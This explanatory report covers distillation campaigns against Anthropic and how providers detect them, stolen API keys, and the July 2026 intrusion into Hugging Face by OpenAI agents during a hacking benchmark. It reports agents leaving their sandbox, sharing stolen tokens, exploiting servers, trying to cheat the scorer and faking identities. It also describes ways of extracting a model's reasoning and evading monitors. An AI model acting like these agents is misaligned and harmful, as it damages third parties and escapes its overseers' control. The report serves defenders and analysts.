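Anthropic therefore looks for accounts that appear to be linked. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. The wording of requests can also link accounts. A request to act as an expert data analyst is harmless by itself, but Anthropic received variations of such prompts tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

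One common way to combine such clues is to treat each account as a point and draw a line between any two that share something unusual. A group of points with many lines between them is a suspected cluster. The lines need weights, because sharing a popular email provider means very little. If a share p of all accounts has a certain feature, a simple weight for two accounts that share it is

log₂(1/p).

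An email provider that a third of customers use has a weight of 1.6, while a payment card that appears on one account in a million has a weight of about 20. Even a rare feature can have an innocent explanation, such as a company paying for all its employees' accounts with one card.

Timing can expose the program that divides the requests among the accounts. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) covers these programs and draws on earlier work such as CopyCatch, a 2013 system for detecting social-network accounts that acted in lockstep. A simple dispatcher gives each request to the next account in turn, so after 667 rounds every account has made 667 requests. Independent users' totals would vary. Even if they all made requests at random at the same average rate, their totals would typically differ from the mean by about √667, or 26, and real users vary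 far more.

Finding the whole cluster matters because the remaining accounts can take over the work of the banned ones. In the simulation in *Inference-Layer Security*, each remaining account can take on up to three times its normal load, so a provider could ban 60% of the accounts without reducing the campaign's volume. Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. But when it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

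### When only the questions are left

A careful attacker can give every account its own payment card and network address. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) examined whether a provider could still find the accounts from their queries. Khilar added simulated campaigns of 50 accounts to about a million real requests to a public chatbot, then tested the finished method on 17 later weeks of data not used to design it.

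The method turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its topic. For each account a, it then computes yₐ, the direction and distance by which the account's topics differ from ordinary traffic of the past month. The similarity of two accounts a and b is

(yₐ · y_b) / (|yₐ| |y_b|),

which is close to 1 if their topics differ from the ordinary in the same direction and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The monitor looks for the group of accounts that move together most and compares it with the most coordinated groups of past weeks. Mixing ordinary questions into each account makes yₐ shorter but doesn't change its direction much, so the similarity largely survives.

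In the main test, this method caught an undisguised campaign every week, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. It still caught 50–57% of campaigns in which half the requests were ordinary questions. In earlier tests, monitors that examined one account at a time caught almost nothing.

These results come from favourable conditions. The 50 accounts made up at least 14% of all accounts in the test, but would make up only 0.05% at a provider with 100,000 accounts. When the share fell to 2.5% or less, Khilar found no version that both worked and kept false alarms low. A provider could still use the method to extend a cluster it has partly found, for example through a shared payment card. When given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method identified 96–100% of all its accounts, although for this test it was also given the campaign's size.

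Honest customers can look just like distillers. When Khilar simulated a team that tested a model on a standard set of maths problems from ten accounts, the monitor raised an alarm every week. There is a general limit behind this. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a share π of weeks, and the provider tolerates false alarms in at most a share α. Any monitor that reacts to the campaign reacts just as often to the harmless group, so it can catch the campaign in at most

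α / π

of weeks. If α is 1% and such a group appears in one week out of five, that is 5%.

Labs that forward their own customers' requests are the hardest to detect this way, because the questions come from real users. Khilar didn't simulate this case but notes that such accounts might still stand out, for instance because they mix many people's conversations. A provider could also slow down suspected accounts at random times and watch whether the work moves elsewhere. In the study's simulations, this test exposed every campaign that reassigned its work, but it also flagged honest teams with a backup account 82–98% of the time.

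### What has happened since February

The campaigns became much larger. Alibaba alone had more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July, over nine times the February total for all three labs, according to Anthropic. DeepSeek had 12.1 million in two weeks of July, about 80 times its February figure. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it, because Alibaba used one fixed prompt in every request, which is very easy to detect.

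In June Anthropic gave two US senators a smaller figure for Alibaba, saying that people linked to the company had used about 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026). The two figures cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together.

Other providers have disclosed less. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries to Gemini in February, according to Lawfare. On its busiest day, Alibaba sent Claude more than that in an average hour. OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025, and Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) says OpenAI and Anthropic both blamed Chinese firms.

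The three American companies now cooperate against distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other labs, cloud providers and authorities so that they can recognise the same actor. This helps because the labs that carry out distillation move between providers. Zhipu, for example, gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model because it considered their safeguards weaker.

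However, the companies disagree on whom to serve. 蕃新聞 cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google legally sell AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Anthropic refuses to serve such subsidiaries.

The US government first responded in April with a White House memo that promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable, according to ASIS International. Lawfare doubted that this would frighten anyone in China. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. The advisory names six companies, five of which also appear in Anthropic's reports. It calls distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy and says the Chinese government probably knows about it.

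The advisory's timeline contains an error. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but both came out after that period, and R1 was released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error is a reason not to rely on the advisory for details, though it doesn't refute the general accusation.

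Its practical advice is more useful. The agencies recommend that providers look for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowance and for subscriptions with far more use than their price would suggest. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. This is riskier because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing why.

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes a defense that doesn't require the provider to decide who is a distiller. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same question can get many different answers. The proposed method makes the random choices for similar questions from different accounts depend on one another. Each user still gets answers with exactly the same probabilities as before, but someone who combines the answers from hundreds of accounts gets less variety, and so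 less to learn from.

### Protecting the reasoning

The distillers often most wanted Claude's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. A student model trained on this text can learn how to solve a problem as well as the solution. Claude now shows only a summary of its reasoning, but several labs found ways to make it reveal the full text, and Zhipu ran a pipeline to clean up the reasoning it had collected.

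Anthropic tested how much showing summaries instead of Claude's full reasoning hinders distillation. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a model trained on the full reasoning solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. So the summaries make the data less useful, but a distiller can still do quite well with them. How much of the 71.8% came from Claude depends on how good the student model was before training.

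In October Anthropic announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new defences had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as applying this figure to reasoning text, so it doesn't mean that the labs collect 90% fewer ordinary answers. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and the company can only count the extraction it detects.

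One of the defences stops API accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation, a common way to trick Claude into revealing its reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that some developers edit conversations for good reasons and have to adapt their programs. At first the restriction applied only to new accounts, which presumably made older accounts more valuable to resellers. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts.

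A classifier also blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate is per request, a developer who makes 125 requests a day could have one wrongly blocked about every eight days. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests to make repeated attempts more expensive, so honest customers also pay for requests blocked by mistake. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack, and has given up meaningful revenue by turning distillers away.

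### Stolen API keys

Resellers open new accounts but also use API keys stolen from companies and individuals, at the owners' expense. Since the account behind a stolen key is genuine, the provider has to notice a change in how it is used, such as requests suddenly arriving from another country or at ten times the usual rate.

Public measurements of this are scarce. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals suspected of belonging to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI keys from companies' software suppliers. They used one key for about three weeks, at its owner's expense, to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

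One of the suspected members used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search their code for keys that developers had left inside. The scanner was TruffleHog, a free program that defenders also use. A company can find such keys first by scanning its app before release. GitHub scans public code for keys and alerts the companies that issued them, which can then cancel them, but this doesn't help with keys inside phone apps. An app should not contain a key at all, because it can send its requests to the developer's own server, which holds the key and controls which requests go through.

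A spending cap limits the damage when a theft goes unnoticed. With a cap of $50 a day, three weeks of misuse would cost the owner at most $1,050. If a thief reaches the cap, the owner's own program also stops until the next day. This disrupts a shop whose customer service depends on the program, but it means somebody will notice the problem.

Keys can also expire automatically. A key stolen at a random time works for another half of its lifetime on average. Keys that last 90 days would have made little difference in the three-week case, because a stolen key would have had 45 days left on average. With keys that last a week, the misuse would have ended within seven days, unless the thieves could still get into the system and collect the replacement. Short lifetimes are only practical if software replaces the keys automatically, as trusted publishing does for uploads to PyPI.

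### Whether distillation is an attack

The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed reported on them, and Alibaba didn't reply to a request for comment in June from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, instead quoted Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at SenseTime, which was also accused three months later. Tian called distillation a common technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind the leading American companies.

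Tian is right about the technique. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) treats the line between theft and standard practice as the main issue. A lab that opened an account in its own name, paid for it and trained on the answers would break Anthropic's terms, but "attack" would be a strong word for that. Using stolen cards and keys is fraud whatever the purpose. Forwarding customers' private data to another company without telling them is also hard to defend, and it harms those customers most.

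The significance of the volumes is also disputed. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1% of the February total and seem unlikely to have made a large difference to a leading model. But a small set of good examples can teach a narrow skill. In Khilar's experiments, a very small model gained 7.5 percentage points on a maths test from 1,000 examples and 15.9 from 10,000. A somewhat larger model, which already had the skill, gained 9.8 points from 100 examples and nothing more from 900. These models were thousands of times smaller than a leading model, so the results show only that the number of exchanges is a poor measure of their effect. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the labs collected.

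The later volumes make it much harder to call the campaigns insignificant. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* points out that the disclosures don't measure how much of China's AI progress came from distillation. Anthropic and the US agencies both have an interest in a high estimate; Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for restricting chip exports to China.

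Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that American companies can stop distillation. The trade in saved exchanges supports this view, since a lab can buy transcripts without querying Claude. The October figures suggest that a provider can at least make the reasoning, the most valuable part of an exchange, much harder to get.

### Privacy and identity checks

To find these campaigns, a provider has to examine a lot of information about its customers. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. The September report also describes the work of people whose requests reached Claude through Moonshot or DeepSeek, such as engineers building a case management system for the Chinese police. They had never signed up with Anthropic and didn't know that it could read their work. The same kind of investigation could expose a journalist or a patient.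 Sharing indicators adds to the risk, because a customer whom one company wrongly suspects may then have trouble at the others.

Khilar recommends that a person review each case before the provider acts. This seems like the minimum safeguard, since the method can't distinguish a distiller from a team testing a model, but reviewing tens of thousands of accounts would take a large staff.

Identity checks address the problem more directly. When Anthropic detects signs of resale, or of use from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, it can require the user to verify their identity, and it bans those who don't. A reseller with 20,000 accounts would need a very large supply of real or forged identities to keep operating. In February Anthropic had also tightened verification in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because resellers used these most often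 to create accounts.

The people in those programmes tend to have the least money and be the least willing to do paperwork. An identity check also excludes people without an accepted document, and travellers or users of privacy services may trigger one by accident. Anthropic checks only suspicious accounts, which spares most customers this trouble. This approach works only as well as the detection behind it, so a fraudulent account that makes six ordinary requests a day may never be checked.

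## The intrusion at Hugging Face by AI agents in July 2026

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used access tokens that existing users had left in public, so an identity check at sign-up would not have kept them out. They used the tokens to upload datasets that attacked the hub's servers. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack, and nobody had asked them to access Hugging Face.

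### What the agents were after

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through one particular flaw. An agent that succeeds obtains a secret string, called a flag, and submits it as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but some reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the internal server that supplied their software packages.

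Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the package server. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for ways to cheat, and guessed that Hugging Face might host material from the benchmark.

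Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found a somewhat different motive in the agents' written reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to compute any flag. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they mainly wanted to learn how the program worked. This explanation seems better supported, because Hugging Face could see the agents' commands but not their reasoning. The agents found little on Hugging Face that would have helped them trick the scoring program.

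### Exposed tokens and malicious datasets

On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on the hub itself. After confirming that the accounts could upload files, it posted the tokens on the message board, where agents working on other tasks could pick them up. Some agents also tried to open new accounts, which the tokens made unnecessary. *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, Swarm traces' study of the material the agents left in public, describes attempts to build programs that solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep bots from signing up.

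Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets so the website can show visitors the first few rows. Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a dataset that referred to files on a server's disk. The server treated those files as part of the dataset and returned their contents. Hugging Face had restricted which outside addresses a dataset could refer to, but not which local files, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. None of the agents' code ran at this stage, but the files contained passwords and tokens that the server used.

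The second flaw was a template injection, in which a program filling in a text template executes part of a stranger's input as commands. The agents used it to run their own code on the servers later that day. The server evaluated the template without the kind of sandbox that Transformers uses for chat templates.

From there the agents collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and source code. The most powerful credential belonged to a shared internal service and, because of a configuration mistake, gave administrator rights in several clusters, which are groups of servers managed as one system. The agents also obtained a signing key that let them issue their own valid tokens, so cancelling the stolen tokens would not have locked them out unless Hugging Face also replaced the key.

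### The scale of the intrusion

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions between the early morning of July 9 and the afternoon of July 13. noze gives the daily figures:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment and setting up a base outside it |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Breaking into servers and clusters |
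| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Copying data, trying to keep access and cleaning up |

Most of the first day's actions took place outside Hugging Face, on a machine the agents had taken over at a cloud company to use as a base. The agents performed 13,834 actions over the other four days.

The agents generated very little traffic for a web server. Even on July 11, they averaged 27 actions per five minutes, while a free Hugging Face account can make 1,000 API calls in that time. The comparison is rough because one action may involve several requests, but no reasonable rate limit would have stopped the intrusion. The number of actions still mattered because the agents could try many different things, and staff later had to make sense of them all.

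OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. The agents gained administrator access in several clusters less than 13 hours after reaching the first of these servers. They also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

The agents read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models, datasets, demo applications or packages. The only customer records the agents read concerned searches on the dataset server. The agents also had permission to change source code, and used it to propose a change that started an automated build job. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached users.

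Dubach warns in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* against reading too much into findings like these. For example, the lack of a bulk transfer in the logs doesn't mean that no data was taken. OpenAI's report supports this caution, since it describes an agent downloading a 731-megabyte private benchmark file. Still, none of the several investigations so far has reported a change to a public model.

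### From one agent to hundreds

On July 16, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to a single "autonomous agent framework". The company didn't know which model was involved or who had started the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's head, thought his team had caught the intrusion before the people behind it could step in. It later turned out that no person was directing the attack.

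OpenAI discovered its part in the intrusion almost by accident. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's own monitoring flagged agents on its internal systems. Its staff investigated, found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in its response to the intrusion, and Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. Both companies had also found the same outside account, which the agents used for storage. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on July 21.

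Hugging Face followed on July 27 with a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which still described the intruder as one agent. The company had reconstructed the events from its own records and from logs it retrieved from the outside machine. Many agents worked through that machine with shared tokens and tools, so they probably looked like one intruder to Hugging Face.

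Only OpenAI had the records needed to tell the agents apart. Wijk and Cotra, who work at the AI evaluator METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on August 26. By matching messages on the board with about 1,300 transcripts, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public. One agent found the first flaw and another reproduced it. Hundreds then stopped what they were doing and began uploading malicious datasets.

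These numbers have some weaknesses. OpenAI supplied the data, and the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers, do most of the reading. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. But when they traced a random sample of 100 messages, they concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The figure of 700 may be off, but the true number was clearly in the hundreds.

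The 17,613 recovered actions average only about 25 for each of the 700 agents, although many of the agents' transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The recovered actions are therefore probably a small part of what the agents did. In September, the Swarm traces researchers decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents had hidden in the public links of a link-shortening service. Hugging Face said the code duplicated material it already had, but it hadn't known about this list of links. Some of the links contained the company's access keys and had been public for more than two months. Hugging Face had cancelled the keys in July, so they no longer worked.

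### A weekend without an alarm

Hugging Face's security software collects signals such as unusual logins, commands and network connections. Most are harmless, so a language model sorts through them and looks for related ones. According to Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, this system connected the signs of the intrusion but didn't rank the alert high enough to reach the on-call team. In noze's slightly different account, several tools produced signals, but nobody had a complete view of the attack while it was running.

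On Saturday, July 11, the agents gained full control of a server at 19:53 UTC and used the overly powerful internal credential at 22:43, so staff had less than three hours to prevent the worst of the intrusion. Staff cut the agents' network access on Monday. An alert on Sunday morning would have come too late to protect the credential, but it could have prevented much of the later copying. The agents carried out 5,022 of the recovered actions (29%) on Sunday and Monday.

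The attack was also weakening on its own. By Sunday morning many of the agents had reached the end of their test runs, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. If the runs had lasted longer, or if a person had restarted them, the delay could have done Hugging Face considerably more harm.

The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches somebody within minutes on any day of the week. It is hard to decide what counts as serious. If the threshold is too low, most alarms will be false, as with PyPI's scanners, and people woken every night for nothing will start to ignore them. But SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for action.

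SANS recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials and fake servers. No legitimate program has a reason to use them, so any use is very likely an attack. Agents that try every credential they find seem especially likely to use the decoys. Checking for repeated fetches by the processing servers might also have helped. The agents' program on those servers fetched its instructions from a public dataset every five seconds, which is odd for a server that displays datasets.

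### Reading the logs with a language model

Hugging Face used language-model agents to review the 17,613 actions in hours. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. A person who spent one minute on each action would need 294 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

Much of the traffic was compressed and encrypted, so an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team eventually recovered. The team then worked out the encoding with the help of the open-weight model GLM-5.2. If it had stopped after the ordinary search, its list of credentials to cancel would have been incomplete. Hugging Face also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, which protects against gaps in such a list.

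The errors that Wijk and colleagues found are a good reason to check a language model's work, because a model can misread logs as well as transcripts. Hugging Face could compare the reconstructed commands with its own server records. According to SANS, the logs also contained agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like malware, which could mislead both people and models.

The team fell back on GLM-5.2 after hosted models, identified by noze as Claude Opus and Claude Fable, refused the material. Running GLM-5.2 in-house also kept the stolen credentials from going to another company.

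### What the providers offered defenders

OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives approved security teams access to its models for defensive work. OpenAI also invited other defenders to apply. Anthropic runs a similar verification programme with separate levels for defenders and red teams, which attack systems with permission.

These programmes let a provider check in advance who is asking. But a company that applies on the day of an attack may be waiting for approval while the intruder moves through its network. PromptArmor, a security company, doubts that the programmes would have solved Hugging Face's problem, because the reduced safeguards often apply to only some of a provider's models.

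Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, although some organisations are exempt. The requirement makes sense for a model that will help with hacking, but a victim may not want another company to store logs that contain its passwords.

Delangue told Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". His company's business depends on such models, but its experience in July supports him on this point. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue. Hugging Face, however, wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. Without them, anyone with a stolen API key could use the strongest models for an attack.

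Platformer reported that frustration over the refusals also led to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 40 organisations that Nvidia launched to develop open security tools. A company that runs an online platform is probably safest if it applies to the providers' programmes and also keeps a tested open-weight model ready. Keeping a model ready costs more, because one as large as GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware that a small registry may not have.

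### The outage of OpenAI's package server

A week before the intrusion, OpenAI's agents brought down the company's shared internal package server. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory software and served as a cache like the one Bitrise installed.

In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes as files on this server. On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights on it. They used the server to run commands and to exchange results and credentials, and by late on July 4 the sustained traffic had made it unavailable. OpenAI gives no request counts and doesn't suggest that the agents meant to cause an outage.

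All the agents logged in with the same credential, so the server couldn't easily tell a thousand light users from one heavy one. This is the reverse of the problem with Sybil accounts. A limit on the shared credential would have slowed every test at once, including those in which the agent was only installing a library. To limit each agent separately, OpenAI would have had to give each one its own credential, which would also have made it easier to see which agents were writing the notes.

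On June 27, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and to the agents' use of the package server, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. When the server later failed, they investigated again and found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, removed the shared credential from new research jobs and blocked the flaws it knew about.

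OpenAI resumed the hacking tests on July 7. The next day, agents were leaving messages again, this time in folder names, and found another way out to the internet. When OpenAI copied the part of the server containing these folders on July 20, it held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these contained messages or pieces of files that the agents had sent one another. A cap on new folders might have slowed these exchanges, although the server also had to create many folders for ordinary packages.

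### Volume and ordinary weaknesses

Hugging Face concluded that a skilled human attacker could have found and used the same weaknesses. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise describes the speed and autonomy as new, but not the methods. OpenAI's report emphasizes the change more, calling groups of attacking agents a "dramatic shift" in what attackers can do. Both views fit the evidence, because making more attempts increases the chance of finding a weakness but can't create one.

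Suppose each attempt has a chance p of finding a way in. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, a person who makes 50 attempts has a 2.5% chance of at least one success. Hugging Face sorted the recovered actions into about 6,280 groups of related steps. If each group were one such attempt, the chance would be about 96%. This calculation treats attempts as independent, but agents learn from failures and share what works, which should raise their chances further. If the weakness doesn't exist, no number of attempts will succeed.

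Most of the agents' actions failed. dyb, in *Attacker Work Effort Finally Has a Unit*, argues that the agents got in by making attempts "in bulk" instead of finding a clever route. This describes the search well but understates the agents' skill, since they also found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. The failed attempts also helped the agents by hiding the successful ones in the logs. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's lesson that fast automated attacks make ordinary weaknesses "more expensive for defenders".

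The exposed tokens were the least important of these weaknesses, even though the intrusion began with them. Anyone can open a free account and upload a dataset, so without the tokens the agents would only have had to get through sign-up. The tokens saved them time and made the uploads look like they came from established users.

They were also the easiest to deal with, because a hub can scan its public datasets for its own tokens, much as GitHub scans public code for keys, and cancel any it finds. In 2024, Hugging Face suspected that someone had accessed secrets stored with its demo applications, so it cancelled the affected tokens and recommended fine-grained ones, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. Fine-grained tokens limit the harm to the user's other repositories, but a token that can write to only one dataset still lets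 an attacker upload a malicious one.

The flaws in the processing servers mattered much more, because they turned an ordinary upload into access to the company's systems. RubyDoc.info had a similar problem in May, when it ran scripts from uploaded packages. Hugging Face has closed the two flaws, but software that reads many file formats will probably have others. It is safer to assume that some upload will eventually take over a processing server, and to give that server nothing worth stealing. The first flaw only let the agents read files, and would have done little harm if those files had contained no secrets.

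The credentials inside the company determined how far the agents could go. If the shared service had had access to only one cluster, the agents would have needed another way into the rest. They might have found one, since they also had the signing key and a key to the private network. Hugging Face has rebuilt the compromised servers, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules for what can run on its clusters. It also blocked programs on the clusters from reaching the cloud service that issues temporary credentials. The agents had used that service to pose as one of the servers.

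## Whether AI agents make high-volume attacks cheaper

OpenAI paid for the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the agents weren't trying to make money. Most attackers have to buy their own accounts and computing time, so a high-volume attack is only worthwhile for them if it earns more than it costs.

### A simple cost model

Suppose an account costs a and survives n requests before the platform bans it. Each request costs q to make, and a share s of the requests succeeds. Over its lifetime the account costs a + nq and produces ns successes, so one success costs

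(a/n + q) / s.

The attack is profitable while this is less than v, the value of a success. A success might be a stolen password or one useful answer from Claude.

Account prices vary a lot between platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives worldwide averages of $0.12 for a verified Amazon account and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Listed prices can be too low because some verification attempts fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large supplier's phone numbers worked only 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If failed attempts cost the same as successful ones, the average American price of $0.26 rises to $1.24 with the first supplier. These prices are for social media and commercial platforms, so they are only a rough guide to the price of an account on a registry or with an API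 provider.

A script's requests cost almost nothing, but an AI agent's requests also use tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for their models. *Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents log in to test websites. One agent, using the old and cheap OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini, used about 32,000 tokens per attempt. That comes to half a cent at the price given in *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated cyber defence. Harder tasks cost more. *StealthBench* (2026) ran agents on hacking challenges 771 times for $345 including scoring, or about 38 cents a run without scoring.

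The table applies these prices to an account that costs $0.26. The success rate of one in a thousand and the two values of n are made up for illustration.

| Attacker | Cost per request | Cost per success, ban after 100 requests | Cost per success, ban after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | almost 0 | $2.60 | $26 |
| Small model filling in a web form | $0.005 | $7.60 | $31 |
| Agent attempting a hacking task | $0.38 | $383 | $406 |

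Banning accounts ten times as fast makes the script's attack ten times as expensive, but raises the cost of the hacking agent's attack by only 6%. Account controls therefore work best against attackers whose requests are cheap. The table also shows why an attacker wouldn't use an agent for everything. If accounts are banned after 100 requests, the hacking agent has to succeed about 147 times as often as the script to match its cost per success. Otherwise, it has to go after something much more valuable to justify the higher cost.

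Each defence changes a different part of the formula:

| Defence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Phone or identity check at sign-up | Raises a |
| Linking accounts and banning them together | Lowers n |
| Proof-of-work challenge, or a charge for blocked requests | Raises q |
| Malware scanning, quarantine, cooldowns | Lowers s |
| Short-lived or narrowly restricted access tokens | Lowers v |

Rate limits don't fit neatly into this table. A lower daily limit reduces n if the platform usually finds a bad account within a day, but it only slows the attacker down if the platform never finds the account.

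The formula also leaves out fixed costs, such as the time someone spends writing the attack software. If these come to F and the attack has N successes, they add F/N to the cost of each success. They add little to the cost of spam, because one script can publish 100,000 packages, but they may be nearly the whole cost of breaking into a single company. Agents save an attacker the most on such break-ins, because no person has to rewrite the software after a failure.

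Agents can also take over work that involves deceiving people. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unapproved action on the live internet. One agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to win approval for it. A person doing this by hand could manage only a few projects at a time.

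### Getting past sign-up checks

An agent still needs a phone number to open an account, and the number costs the same whether an agent or a person uses it. The Cambridge researchers consider SIM cards a choke point for this reason. CAPTCHAs, by contrast, work only if machines are bad at solving them.

In 2025, AI was no cheaper than people at solving CAPTCHAs. *COGNITION* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 18 types of CAPTCHA. The easier types, such as picking out an animal, cost less than 10 cents per solved puzzle with GPT-5, while services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs charged 0.5 to 2 cents. The models did badly at counting objects in a cluttered picture or clicking on an exact spot. When the researchers added such tasks to one of the easy puzzles, the best models' success rate fell from over 95% to zero.

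Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested newer models in June 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on ordinary puzzles:

| Condition | Best agent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain page | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% |
| Page with distracting content | Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% |
| Harder puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% |
| Clicks and mouse movements also checked | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% |

In the last test, Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 24% of attempts. Models have improved since June, so these rates are probably out of date. Even a 24% success rate would be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, since it means about four attempts per account.

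For most puzzles, it hardly matters whether AI agents make attacks cheaper, because solutions are already cheap to buy. Ousat and colleagues tested seven commercial solving services, which charge between $0.10 and $5 per 1,000 puzzles. All seven solved every challenge from reCaptcha v2, Google's grid of pictures. At those prices, a puzzle adds at most half a cent to the cost of an account, compared with $0.26 for the phone check.

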